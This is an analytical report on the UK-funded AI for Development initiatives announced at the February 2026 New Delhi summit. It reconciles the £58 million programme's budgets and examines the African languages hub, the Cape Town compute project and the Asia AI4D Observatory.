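# The UK's AI for Development initiatives announced at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

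## What was announced in New Delhi, and by whom

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the UK announced support for three initiatives under Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D): a research network on AI policy in Asia, a hub for African languages, and a computing hub at the University of Cape Town. AI4D is an aid programme that pays for AI research, tools and policy work in Africa and Asia. Most of the money comes from the UK's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) adds some of its own, picks the projects and manages the grants. IDRC is a public corporation that Canada's Parliament created in 1970, according to its *Call for concept notes* (2025).

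The UK's share is official development assistance (ODA), government aid that under international rules must have the welfare of developing countries as its main purpose. Part of this money pays for "compute", the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. Compute comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel.

AI4D also describes nearly everything it funds as "responsible AI". IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) defines this as designing, developing and deploying AI systems that are "ethical, inclusive and sustainable", and the AI4D website adds "safe" and "rights-based". These are aims with no threshold a system has to pass, so the label alone rules out very little.

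### The press release and the speech

The FCDO funds AI4D, but the technology ministry's press office issued the UK government's press release, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), on Monday 16 February, at the start of summit week. David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, led the UK delegation. Andy Burnham has since become Prime Minister and given Narayan a cabinet role, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UK PM Burnham Rewards AI Minister With Cabinet Role* (2026). Ed Miliband took over the FCDO in July, as the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) records.

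Most of the release describes future events. In it, Lammy "is expected to speak" on a panel that Friday about global languages and "will announce" support for the language hub, one of "3 new initiatives". Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026), a session report with a transcript, shows him announcing all three at the panel on 20 February. His wording differed slightly from Monday's release, and other speakers on the stage described the same projects differently again.

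The release gives a target of 40 African languages, "benefitting up to 700 million people". Lammy said more than 40. Later in the same session, Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, gave the hub's goal as 50 languages and one billion people. Nobody explained the difference. The UK may be counting only the languages it funds, but anyone checking the pledge in a few years will need to know which number to use. Neither the release nor the speech sets a standard for when AI "works" in a language, which seems to me the bigger omission.

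Claims about the Cape Town hub vary more. The release says only that UK investment "will help build" it. Lammy called it "Africa's first dedicated public sector AI computer cluster", and IDRC's president, Julie Delahanty, called it the first dedicated high-performance computing cluster for public institutions in Africa. The project record, IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*, makes a much narrower claim, that it is the first cluster solely for development-focused AI research at universities. A month after the summit, the University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) said the university "will establish" the cluster, so it did not yet exist when Lammy announced it in February.

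The Asia AI4D Observatory has the vaguest description of the three. According to the release, it will support "responsible AI innovation and governance across South and Southeast Asia". Lammy called it a new network for research, governance and the protection of rights. LIRNEasia (2026), the think tank that leads it, says it launched in February 2026 and will run for three years. NDTV's *UK Brings AI-Focused Diplomacy To India At AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) described it as a key announcement of the visit.

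Neither the release nor the published transcript of Lammy's speech gives a sum for any of the three, though the transcript starts partway through his opening remarks, so he could have given a figure before that. The only AI4D figure in the release is £58 million, which an endnote describes as the UK's "overall" contribution to the programme. IDRC's record for the Cape Town project lists total funding of CAD 8,373,900 over 36 months, and its *Asia AI4D Observatory* record lists CAD 2,998,300 over the same period. Together that is a little over £6 million at the exchange rate in AI4D's own 2023 figures, and neither record separates the UK's share from Canada's.

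The UK government could have published funding figures for individual projects in February. When it announced AI projects around the G20 meeting in Cape Town in 2025, it gave a figure of £2.75 million for one of them, an alliance with IDRC and the philanthropic funder Community Jameel to gather evidence on AI's social effects.

Lammy's panel also included two announcements separate from the three. Lammy announced support for four start-ups through the GSMA Foundation, including a Moroccan firm that makes voice interfaces in local dialects for people with limited literacy. Chair then announced LINGUA Africa, an open call with Microsoft and the Gates Foundation for language projects. Microsoft has since reported that 26 projects were selected, covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages.

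### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that the UK began. According to the law firm Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that they needed to cooperate against the risks of "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. The next summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. techUK (2026), the trade association for British technology companies, says the focus moved over those years from existential risk to "strategic deployment".

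India wanted the summit to produce tangible results for development, and its guest list was far wider than those of earlier summits. In the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026), António Guterres congratulated India on holding the first AI summit in the global South. New Delhi drew over 300,000 people, according to techUK's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), compared with around 3,000 in Paris. More than 80 countries, including the UK, endorsed a declaration that all of humanity should share in AI's benefits. The declaration has no binding means of enforcement, and techUK notes that Amnesty International found its rhetoric stronger than its commitments. The US delegation rejected global governance of AI altogether.

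Development aid was part of the AI summits from the start, so it did not simply replace safety on the agenda. The UK and its partners announced their AI4D funding on the first day of the Bletchley summit, though that meeting was mainly about safety. By 2026, aid was central enough that a Deputy Prime Minister could build a speech around it.

Canada co-chaired the summit's working group on science with India and Singapore, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, led the Canadian delegation. IDRC supported Canada in that role and expected to take part, with its research partners, in more than 30 sessions. It described the summit as a shift from principles of responsible AI "toward demonstrable impact". That is a demanding standard, and IDRC endorsed it in the same week that its partner announced a computing cluster that had not been built.

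### How AI4D began

IDRC was working on AI for development well before the UK joined. It published a white paper on AI and human development in 2018, and in 2020 it started AI4D Africa with Sweden's aid agency, Sida. The two put in CAD 20 million for policy centres, university laboratories and local projects. The next schemes were CAD 8 million for work on COVID-19 in 2021 and, in 2022, a CAD 15 million programme on global health and a CAD 3 million index that compares how countries handle responsible AI.

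The UK launched its AI for Development programme with IDRC in September 2023, around the UN General Assembly (AI News, 2023). About six weeks later it presented the programme again at Bletchley, this time with money and a larger group of funders. The Independent listed the pledges as £38 million from the UK, £20.5 million from IDRC and £24.7 million from the Gates Foundation.

Two of the three initiatives announced in February 2026 carry out promises the UK made in 2023. Elizabeth Greenberg, reporting on the 2023 launch, listed its goals as at least eight AI research labs at African universities, sound regulation in at least ten countries, and AI for the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) also promised support for computing power in Africa. By 2026, the language target had fallen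 from 46 to 40.

AI4D's second phase began in 2024. At the G7 summit in Italy that June, the UK and Canada extended the programme to poorer countries in the Indo-Pacific. IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region* puts the extra funding at CAD 34.7 million (about £20 million) from the UK and CAD 6.9 million from IDRC. That £20 million and the £38 million from Bletchley add up to £58 million, the figure in the February release, which strongly suggests that the headline sum contained no new money. The FCDO's *Annual Review* (2025) dates the current programme from April 2024 to March 2029.

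The language hub was also operating before Lammy spoke. In January 2026 it invited proposals for datasets in 50 African languages, and HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) already listed the FCDO and IDRC among the hub's backers. The Observatory is therefore the most likely of the three to be new, though the 2024 expansion had already included a promise of work on AI governance in Asia.

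### Why the two governments say they are paying

The development case rests on the idea that companies will not do this work unaided. Ankur Vora of the Gates Foundation argued this most plainly on Lammy's panel. He said firms build models for English and Mandarin because those languages are profitable and smaller ones are not, so funders should treat language resources as a public good. Delahanty made a similar point about hardware, citing an IDRC study that found compute far more expensive in an African country than in Germany or the UK. Lammy described a choice between AI that divides people and AI that is safe, inclusive and equitable.

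Canadian ministers have given much the same reasons, along with some foreign policy ones. In 2023 Ahmed Hussen, then minister of international development, spoke of using AI for sustainable development while reducing its risks. A year later François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, tied the Asian expansion to Canada's Indo-Pacific Strategy.

The UK's February release puts far more weight on Britain's own economy. In it, Lammy says the government is acting "to deliver UK jobs, growth and prosperity". The release cites £1.3 billion of Indian investment in the UK and more than £47.5 billion that British firms earn from business in India. On 19 February Lammy promoted the UK–India trade deal as a basis for closer work on technology and for £25 billion of investment, according to Lokmat Times' *India-UK FTA, fantastic foundation* (2026). Narayan was back in India on 3 December with a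 plan for four British AI companies to test their products with Indian firms. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) presents the plan as a boost to growth in both countries and does not mention AI4D.

None of this shows that AI4D money serves British exporters. The commercial language was about the trip as a whole, and two of the three initiatives are in Africa, where they do little for trade with India. But the main purpose of ODA has to be the welfare of developing countries. Any diplomatic benefit to the minister came with the speech, while the people the programme is meant to help have to wait for its results.

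### What would settle it

A reader who wants to judge the pledge needs answers to four questions.

- What did the UK add in February 2026 that it had not already promised or begun to fund?
- What does the money pay for, and how much of it reaches researchers and organisations in Africa and Asia?
- What have the three initiatives delivered so far, in published research, usable datasets and working GPUs?
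- What changed for anyone as a result?

The last is by far the hardest. Shekar Sivasubramanian, who runs the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI, gave the panel an example. His organisation holds a very large collection of children's speech in local languages, which he said was of no use until the group built a tool that listens to a child read a paragraph aloud and shows the teacher which words the child misread.

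## What the £58 million pays for and how it reaches projects

The £58 million is for the whole of AI4D over five years. The published budgets of the three initiatives add up to about a quarter of that, and some of that quarter is the Gates Foundation's money. It is unclear whether £58 million is the programme's total budget or only the UK's share. In the main text of its February release, the UK government wrote of "the £58 million AI for Development (AI4D) programme", but in the notes it wrote that the UK "has contributed" £58 million. Both can't be right, because Canada also funds the programme.

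### Reconciling the totals

*AI for Development* (2025), the FCDO's annual review of April 2025, puts the ministry's own approved budget at £53 million and the total including IDRC's money at £63.6 million. Neither figure matches the £58 million. In March 2026 the University of Cape Town described AI4D differently again, as a "£58 million co-funded partnership".

Comparing the Canadian-dollar figures with the sterling ones clears up most of the confusion. In 2023 IDRC valued its new partnership with the FCDO at nearly CAD 70 million and its own share at CAD 11.2 million, so the UK's share was just under CAD 59 million. The table also includes IDRC's figures for the 2024 expansion into Asia. It converts the sums at CAD 1.75 to the pound, the rate implied by AI4D's figures for the expansion (£20 million, or CAD 35 million).

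| | UK (FCDO) | Canada (IDRC) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 partnership | CAD 58.8m | CAD 11.2m | CAD 70.0m |
| 2024 expansion into Asia | CAD 34.7m | CAD 6.9m | CAD 41.6m |
| Sum | CAD 93.5m | CAD 18.1m | CAD 111.6m |
| Sum in pounds | £53.4m | £10.3m | £63.8m |
| Annual review, April 2025 | £53.0m | £10.6m | £63.6m |

Every column is within £0.5 million of the FCDO's figures. So £53 million is very probably the UK's commitment to the partnership with IDRC, and £63.6 million is the partnership's total. IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025) gives the same total in Canadian dollars, as "110M CAD".

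The £58 million is the £38 million from Bletchley plus the £20 million for Asia. The £38 million appears to include IDRC's CAD 11.2 million already, because AI4D's website equates it with CAD 68 million and describes it as a partnership between the two agencies. The £20 million matches the UK's contribution alone. If so, the £58 million includes all of the UK's money and IDRC's first contribution, but not IDRC's second. The university's word "co-funded" would then be more accurate than the government's endnote, although the full co-funded total is higher.

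This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, in which the UK government presented the £38 million as its own contribution. The Independent listed it beside a separate £20.5 million from IDRC. So the UK may have set aside £58 million and be spending about £5 million of it outside the partnership with IDRC. Alternatively, it may have added £5 million after April 2025, but this seems less likely, because the two announcements already added up to £58 million in June 2024, ten months before the FCDO put its budget at £53 million. The published figures are not enough to show which explanation is right. The safest figure for UK money going through IDRC is £53 million, with the other £5 million unexplained.

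Some sources give larger totals. The £80 million announced at Bletchley, which the government equated with $100 million, covered every funder in the wider group, including the Gates Foundation. These funders coordinate through the AI4D Collaborative, whose website gives a commitment of more than $100 million. This appears to be the same sum.

"Contributed" is a generous word, because most of the headline figure was still only promised when the FCDO last published a disbursement total, in its April 2025 review. One year into the five-year programme, it had disbursed £6,455,678, or about 12% of its £53 million, and the rest depended on later budgets. A slow start is normal for a research programme, which has to design projects before it can pay for them, and the UK will have paid out more by the time Lammy spoke.

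### What the three initiatives cost

At the same rate of CAD 1.75 to the pound, the three published amounts add up as follows.

| Initiative | Published amount | In pounds | Named funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia AI4D Observatory | CAD 2,998,300 | £1.7m | FCDO, IDRC |
| Cape Town compute project | CAD 8,373,900 | £4.8m | FCDO, IDRC, with USAID also named |
| African languages investment | £8 million | £8.0m | FCDO, IDRC, Gates Foundation |
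| Total | | £14.5m | |

That is 25% of £58 million, and the share still rounds to 25% at the exchange rate of CAD 1.79 to the pound implied by AI4D's 2023 figures.

The £58 million is more than the UK's share, mainly because it includes £8 million for languages that the FCDO describes as a joint investment with the Gates Foundation. This is almost certainly the $10 million pledge that Cheney (2025) reported for the development news site Devex during the Paris summit, in *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*. The two amounts match at the exchange rate the UK government used at Bletchley. Half of the money can be traced through the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), which records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months to that organisation, based in Kilifi, Kenya.

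Without the Gates half, about £10.5 million remains, or 18% of the £58 million. On the published budgets, this is the most the UK can be paying for the three initiatives, and it is probably paying less because IDRC also contributes. If the UK covered the same proportion of these projects as of the whole programme, roughly five-sixths, it would pay just under £9 million. This is only a guess, because the FCDO and IDRC each pay for particular budget lines in the Asian work in full, which makes the overall proportion a poor guide to the UK's share of the Observatory's costs.

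The compute and language budgets are also uncertain. IDRC lists the compute project under both AI4D and a collaboration with USAID, the American aid agency that has since closed, and the record does not separate the funders' contributions. IDRC also announced CAD 1.5 million for compute at the G7 summit in June 2025, and it is unclear whether the CAD 8.4 million includes it. The £8 million for languages may be out of date. LINGUA Africa now involves Google.org as well as the Gates Foundation and Microsoft, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and the February release gives no amount for the promised "new UK support".

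The full joint investment of $10 million is a fifth of what its backers think the job requires. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney that it would take $50 million over four years to "unlock the language capability" of about 40 African languages, the same number the UK cited in its press release.

The other three-quarters of the programme pays for a wide range of work, most of it under way before the summit. By April 2025 the FCDO counted 12 AI laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries. Ten had UK support, though two of those ten had yet to open. The FCDO also listed three policy hubs, which advise governments in different parts of Africa, and three networks that support AI projects in agriculture, reproductive health and gender. UK money had also topped up existing IDRC health projects, including regional hubs in Latin America and the Middle East, so some of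 the funding goes beyond Africa and Asia.

Later additions include a University of Cape Town hub on AI safety, peace and security, and the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which pays for studies of whether AI tools work. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* lists the alliance's funding as more than CAD 5 million, shared with Google.org and Community Jameel.

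The compute project is large by AI4D's standards. IDRC's *Gender and Responsible AI Network (GRAIN) scaling hub* lists a grant of CAD 1,004,500 over 24 months for a network that works across several African countries. The Observatory gets about twice as much per year as that network, and the compute project gets more than five times as much.

### What was new in February 2026

Of the three initiatives, the languages work has the longest documented history. Funders were already consulting African researchers about a joint approach in September 2024 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a large African AI conference, in Dakar. They pledged $10 million in February 2025, when Masakhane was in talks to become the hub. In April 2025 the FCDO described the joint investment as set up and close to launching. The Hub then ran a pilot funding round in 2025 and, according to HapaKenya, had the FCDO's backing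 by January 2026. "New UK support" could still mean an extra grant, but nobody can check this without knowing the sum.

The UK promised computing power for Africa at Bletchley. By April 2025 the FCDO was reporting that its partnership had attracted money from USAID and the Gates Foundation for "a new compute initiative". That June IDRC said AI4D would support access to GPUs, data centres and cloud computing, but it named no host university. The decision to build a cluster, and to put it in Cape Town, is therefore the part of the February announcement most likely to be new.

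The Observatory is the newest of the three, but preparations for AI4D's work in Asia were under way a year before it launched. The FCDO reported that the research group Digital Asia Hub was already looking for projects and had helped run a consultation workshop alongside the digital rights conference RightsCon in February 2025.

The summit brought one new project, one newly named site and an unspecified amount of further support for an existing hub. None of the published totals rose, so adding the February announcement to those of 2023 and 2024 would count the same money twice. The announcement was still legitimate, since a five-year budget has to be turned into individual grants at some point, and those decisions are real.

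### Following a pound

UK money for AI4D comes from the FCDO, where the Research and Evidence Directorate oversees research funding, according to IDRC. It goes first to IDRC, which the FCDO calls the programme's "Delivery Unit". IDRC drafts the business plans and budgets, and a management group meets every quarter to review these drafts and monitor spending and risk. An executive committee of two senior officials, one from the FCDO and one from IDRC, gives final approval and decides how much risk the programme may take. No African or Asian institution has a seat on that committee, which seems slightly at odds with the programme's promise of local leadership.

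About 14p of the pound then goes on running the programme. In the 2024/25 financial year the FCDO's money divided like this:

- 86.0% went on research and dissemination, meaning payments to grantees and outside consultants
- 4.9% went on programme delivery, meaning staff and travel
- 9.1% went on indirect costs, the general overheads that belong to no single project

Of the £6.46 million disbursed by the time of the review, roughly £5.6 million therefore went to research and £0.9 million to everything else. The research figure overstates what researchers received, because it also covers work for the whole portfolio, such as scoping studies. The FCDO says that most of it went directly into grants but does not give the split.

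For the 14p, the UK gets an organisation that already knew the field. IDRC checks each institution before signing a contract, adjusts the payment schedule to the risk it finds, and compares budgets with actual costs. It brought 34 projects into the programme in the first year, partly because 15 of them came from the earlier phase with Sweden. The FCDO would have struggled to do the same from scratch, and probably couldn't have done it for less.

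Using a Canadian public body also has drawbacks. Each project in the African work needed financial approval from both agencies, which the FCDO called a "double burden". The division by budget line in Asia is meant to remove it. UK aid money also becomes subject to Canadian research security rules, which bar Canada's research funders from supporting researchers affiliated with certain named organisations. This could narrow the choice of partners in Asia even where the UK has no objection, and IDRC has been studying how many potential partners in the Indo-Pacific the rules would exclude.

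The rest of the pound goes to a lead institution, such as LIRNEasia for the Observatory. Some lead institutions do the work themselves, while others run competitions and pass the money on. In one example from the FCDO's review, IDRC funded AI4PEP, a network on pandemic preparedness, which in turn funded a team at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. The team trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats so that health workers could tell from the sound which species are present and where disease might spread.

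The Languages Hub passes on money in the same way. Its January 2026 call was open to non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions based in Africa, according to HapaKenya, and the pilot a year earlier drew 93 applications from 22 countries. Chair told the New Delhi panel that 40% of the Hub's funding will go to practical uses of the languages work, according to Digital Watch's transcript. The rest has to cover data, research and strengthening the organisations involved. The Hub's costs for running competitions and supervising the winners also come out of the 86p.

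In Cape Town, part of the money passes through another organisation before it reaches researchers. The FCDO and IDRC are paying for social research at the University of Cape Town on who gets to use the cluster, through the Mozilla Foundation, an American non-profit. Mozilla also helped organise the project's first workshop, in May 2026. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) describes it as a working session to help design the project rather than a formal launch.

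### Donors that coordinate but do not pool their money

The Gates Foundation paid its grant to Masakhane directly, not through IDRC, although the FCDO counts it as part of a joint investment. The AI4D Funders Collaborative generally works this way. Its donors meet to align their plans, but each keeps its own budget and contracts.

The group began meeting regularly in 2023, convened by the FCDO and IDRC. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* lists two other members, the Gates Foundation and Germany's development ministry, and the AI4D Collaborative adds Japan's aid agency. Lammy also mentioned Sweden and Community Jameel as partners. USAID was a member until the US government dismantled the agency.

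The case for this arrangement is that it stops donors from paying for the same thing twice, or from each paying for something too small to be useful. The best evidence that it works is the languages investment, where two donors agreed on a single hub instead of paying separately for datasets that might have overlapped. The Evidence Alliance came out of the same group.

The arrangement also makes the money harder to follow. The same languages investment appears as a $10 million pledge in Paris, as £8 million in a UK annual review, as a $5 million grant in the Gates Foundation's records and, at least in part, as UK support in New Delhi. Each description may be accurate, but no single account lists them together. The FCDO has also stopped scoring this part of the work. During 2024/25 it removed an output on bringing funders together around a common approach from the programme's results framework.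 The same review named the Collaborative as one of the year's main achievements.

Uyi Stewart of the non-profit Data.org, speaking to Cheney, called for a much more tightly organised body like Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, where donors, companies and local organisations work through one structure instead of scattered projects. A common fund would be far easier to audit, but it would be slower to set up, and donors would have to give up some control over their money, which aid ministries seldom like. Loose coordination was probably the realistic choice for a group whose members had been meeting regularly only since 2023.

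### Can the institutions absorb the money?

The FCDO lists the "limited absorptive capacity" of African institutions among the programme's risks. Better coordination among donors could make this problem worse, because donors who agree on priorities may also choose the same few recipients. Governments, companies and the Collaborative are all funding compute and languages, and there are relatively few institutions to receive the money.

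A university that wins a large grant has to recruit staff, buy equipment, keep accounts that satisfy each donor and report on time. If its administration can't grow as fast as its income, money goes unspent or researchers spend their days on paperwork. More donors with different forms add to the problem, even when the university could otherwise manage the total amount.

The review shows how quickly commitments accumulate at a strong institution. The AI laboratory at Kwame Nkrumah University has its own AI4D grant and another to coordinate the other laboratories. It has also received €1.03 million from the French embassy and separate money from the FCDO's office in Ghana, and it works on projects with Google. The FCDO presents this as a success, and it is, since other funders evidently trust the laboratory, but taking on so many commitments can also overload an institution. The University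 of Cape Town could face the same risk because it now hosts both AI4D's compute project and its safety hub, though it has long experience of running research computing and plans to hire four more technical staff for the cluster.

Many people want the money. The Masakhane African Languages Hub received more than 800 applications in its third funding round. This suggests that organisations able to manage and account for large sums are scarcer than teams with ideas, though it doesn't show how many of the applicants could have managed a grant well.

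The FCDO said in April 2025 that IDRC had responded by exploring the use of "higher-capacity" intermediaries, which would take on the larger sums while helping African institutions strengthen their own financial management. The Mozilla Foundation's role in Cape Town looks like an example, although neither the university nor IDRC has said that this is why Mozilla is involved. The Languages Hub does a similar job from within Africa by splitting a large investment into grants that small teams can manage.

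A foreign intermediary can start at once, but it takes a share for its own costs and gains the experience of managing large grants that African institutions need to receive the money directly next time. Using an African intermediary builds that experience where it is missing, but carries a higher risk of delay in the early years. The FCDO says it wants local leadership in either case. It has not said when an outside intermediary should hand over, and without a date or condition, a temporary arrangement could easily last until the programme ends in 2029.

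## The Asia AI4D Observatory: research meant to shape AI policy

The Asia AI4D Observatory studies how people in South and Southeast Asia use AI, and tries to get governments to act on what it learns. It doesn't build AI systems and has no authority over anyone. Its budget is about CAD 3 million over 36 months.

IDRC justifies the project by saying that Asia has over half of the world's AI users, and by citing a UN Development Programme estimate that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual economic growth. The harms it lists are job losses, restrictions on human rights, and further disadvantage for women and young people. Few would object to helping governments get more of the benefits and less of the harm, but it is much less obvious that a research network can do this.

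### From a map to a policy

A policy observatory collects the same kinds of information about many countries, keeps it up to date and turns it into advice. In Asia, researchers start by recording which AI tools people are using and which conditions help or hinder their use. LIRNEasia lists six conditions: data, compute, algorithms, skills and labour, the climate for innovation and investment, and policy and regulation. Looking at all six should help to find the one that is holding a country back. For example, if a health ministry has good patient records but nobody able to test a diagnostic tool, a new law on data sharing would achieve little.

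Researchers then choose particular uses of AI, in fields such as health, education, agriculture and climate resilience, and write case studies of them. AI4D commissioned a similar 2024 study from the research firm Caribou Digital, which interviewed eight organisations, including one in Mali that uses AI to make schoolbooks in local languages. The FCDO says the study was meant to document "promising" uses. This makes it less useful for policy, because an official deciding whether to buy a system also needs to know about failures. The Observatory plans a public collection of "responsible AI use cases", which could easily leave out failures too.

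The Observatory then turns the findings into material officials can use, such as comparisons of different countries' laws or a framework for assessing an AI system before approving it. Finally, it takes this material to governments and regional bodies through training, advice and meetings. LIRNEasia plans to spread the work over three years.

| Period | What the Observatory has committed to |
|---|---|
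| Year 1 | Studies of the six conditions; a comparison of existing AI indices; a "community of practice", meaning a group of practitioners who learn from each other; at least one framework for evaluating responsible AI |
| Years 2 and 3 | Policy work with governments; training; "scope-a-thons" for developers of AI tools; at least one large regional meeting |
| Throughout | Updates to the maps, country comparisons and collection of use cases |

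The plan also covers the priorities of women, disabled people and Indigenous communities in selected countries, and AI's use of water, energy and land. It does not name the countries or set a target number of tools or policies, so an outsider will find it hard to judge in 2029 whether it succeeded or failed.

The Asian network may also duplicate the work of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD already runs an AI policy observatory with a database of national policies, a catalogue of tools and a kit for mapping a country's AI policies. It covers the region too, most recently in *From dialogue to delivery* (2026), an article on making AI governance work in Southeast Asia. Another general list of national strategies would add little, so the Asian network needs to offer something the OECD can't easily get from Paris, such as knowledge of how a district hospital or a labour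 office uses an AI tool.

### The four organisations in charge

LIRNEasia, which leads the network, is based in Colombo and works mainly on digital policy and regulation. According to its *People Archive*, it began with two full-time staff and an executive director and now has over 40 people, 15 of them in the Colombo office and the rest around the world. It describes its mission as "catalyzing policy change" through research.

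LIRNEasia has done both parts of this work before. Its report *Responsible AI in Asia* (2025), by Merl Chandana and Sukitha Bandaranayake, presents the Asian findings of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries. LIRNEasia also runs the Asian part of a research network on the future of work. It chose five projects by competition in 2024 and will support them until 2027 (LIRNEasia, 2025).

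The other three bring different strengths:

- The East-West Management Institute is an American non-profit that works on the rule of law and civil society.
- JustJobs Network studies employment. JustJobs Network has published case studies from Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia on women, AI and training for work, and its other subjects include young people's move from school into jobs.
- EngageMedia works on digital rights. It published Jun-E Tan's report on the governance of AI in Southeast Asia in December 2021, more than four years before the Observatory began.

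EngageMedia also has experience of building networks, through the digital rights assembly it organised in 2023. According to a report quoted by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), 91% of participants at one session said they wanted to belong to a lasting network, but working out what this meant in practice would take more time. The Observatory's community of practice will probably face the same difficulty, since taking part in a network requires much more time than joining one.

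Neither LIRNEasia nor the East-West Management Institute has said publicly which partner leads which part of the work. The partners' past projects suggest that JustJobs Network may lead on skills and labour, and EngageMedia on rights. If the four leaders split the budget of roughly CAD 1 million a year evenly, each would have about CAD 250,000 a year before paying for events or outside researchers.

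### The first ten months

The Observatory has produced little public work so far. For the week of its launch, IDRC listed a roundtable in New Delhi on AI and "social empowerment", hosted by LIRNEasia and JustJobs Network. By July 2026, LIRNEasia had begun preliminary research on the six conditions and on what can be learned about the region from existing AI indices.

In September, seven months after the launch, it advertised for a firm to build the Observatory's website, which is meant to hold the collection of use cases. *Request for Proposals* (Perera, 2026) set a deadline of 29 September and described the site as a "searchable, interactive regional knowledge repository".

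*Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation* (Ameresekere, 2026) reports that LIRNEasia brought together researchers and journalists in Colombo on 3 November. A public panel on how to develop language models for local languages followed. LIRNEasia, an AI4D grantee, did not present either event as the Observatory's work, and not everything it does can be credited to AI4D.

The Observatory does not appear to have published a finished mapping study, case study or policy tool by early December 2026. This is not yet a failure, because the first year runs until February 2027 and consists mostly of preparation. By then the community of practice should exist and at least one evaluation framework should be ready. If neither is in place, the remaining two years will begin to seem too short for the policy work. There is little room for an extension, because 36 months from the launch is February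 2029 and AI4D itself ends that March.

### How AI4D came to Asia

The launch came 20 months after the G7 announcement of June 2024, when IDRC set out four aims for the new region: postgraduate training in AI at public universities, shared digital infrastructure such as computing power and open datasets, support for people building AI tools, and better governance. The Observatory deals mainly with governance.

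According to the FCDO, Digital Asia Hub used desk research, visits and consultations to find out what to fund, and analysed the views gathered at the February 2025 workshop alongside RightsCon. Most people who attend RightsCon already care about digital rights, so a workshop there was an easy way to reach activists and researchers from many countries at once, but a less effective way to hear from finance ministries or small businesses.

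The expansion has also narrowed geographically. IDRC said AI4D would extend to poorer countries in South and Southeast Asia and the Pacific, but the Observatory covers South and Southeast Asia, and LIRNEasia mentions the wider Asia-Pacific only as an audience for its materials.

IDRC's *AI4D labs coordination hub for Asia* describes a separate project for universities, which plans to set up three research laboratories, chosen by competition, and a regional hub to coordinate them and pass on their grants. The project has CAD 2,932,300 over 36 months, almost exactly as much as the Observatory. Most of that will go to the laboratories, so with an even split each would receive between about CAD 490,000 and CAD 980,000. AI4D seems to have learned from Africa, where it funded coordination only after the first laboratories were running.

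The two projects ought to depend on each other, because the laboratories will know what it takes to build and test AI tools locally and the Observatory will have contacts in government. But IDRC also expects the labs hub to share evidence with policymakers, so the two could end up approaching the same officials separately. Together they account for only about 14% of the CAD 41.6 million that the UK and Canada announced for the expansion.

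### Canada's rules on Named Research Organizations

The Canadian research security rules that could narrow AI4D's choice of partners in Asia took effect on 1 May 2024. They use a list of technology areas, including digital infrastructure and human-machine integration, and a list of what Canada calls Named Research Organizations, which are foreign institutions with links to military, defence or state security bodies. The second list had 103 institutions in 2024, according to the University of Waterloo, and Academica's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships* places them in China, Iran and Russia.

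Under the Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*, a university can't get a grant to advance a sensitive technology if anyone on the research team is affiliated with a listed institution or receives money or in-kind support from one. Research outside the sensitive areas is unaffected, even if a team member has such a link.

The policy was written for Canada's main research councils and its research infrastructure fund, not for aid. But the FCDO said in its April 2025 review that IDRC, as a government research funder, would also apply the rules. The FCDO described them more broadly than the Canadian government does, as a ban on funding researchers who have these affiliations, without mentioning the condition about sensitive technology. An AI4D team with such affiliations that compares AI laws could lose its funding under the FCDO's description, but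 probably not under the Canadian government's.

The list covers only China, Iran and Russia, so it includes no university in Sri Lanka or Vietnam. Any problem would come from individual researchers' ties to listed institutions, for example a computer scientist in Hanoi who also holds a post at a listed Chinese university or whose laboratory gets equipment from one. IDRC's study of how common such ties are uses records of published papers to see where researchers work and with whom. This should pick up joint posts but is less likely to pick up gifts of equipment, which papers often don't mention.

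The rules pose less of a risk to the Observatory, whose leaders are think tanks and non-profits that do policy research, than to the university laboratories, which will do technical work. Many Asian universities also have Chinese partners. The rules are reasonable on security grounds, but they have an awkward drawback for a programme about AI in Asia: they may exclude some of the people who know most about the Chinese systems that neighbouring countries are adopting.

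### What the African work achieved

AI4D tried this method in its first phase, when it invited independent African research organisations to compete for funding to influence national AI policies. Its *Call for Proposals for Policy Research Centres* offered CAD 2.5 million for two centres over three years, or CAD 1.25 million each. The Asian network has a little over twice that for its whole region.

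The programme has three policy hubs in Africa. The one in Senegal covers West and Central Africa, the one in Kenya covers East Africa and the one in South Africa covers southern Africa. The Senegalese hub belongs to Niyel, an advocacy firm that explains to several French-speaking governments what they stand to gain or lose from AI policy. The African Observatory on Responsible AI shares knowledge across the programme and holds events, including a conference with the FCDO, Google and the African Leadership University. AI4D later gave the Observatory a grant to work with Niyel on coordinating the hubs' dealings with governments, which suggests that these had not been coordinated well enough before.

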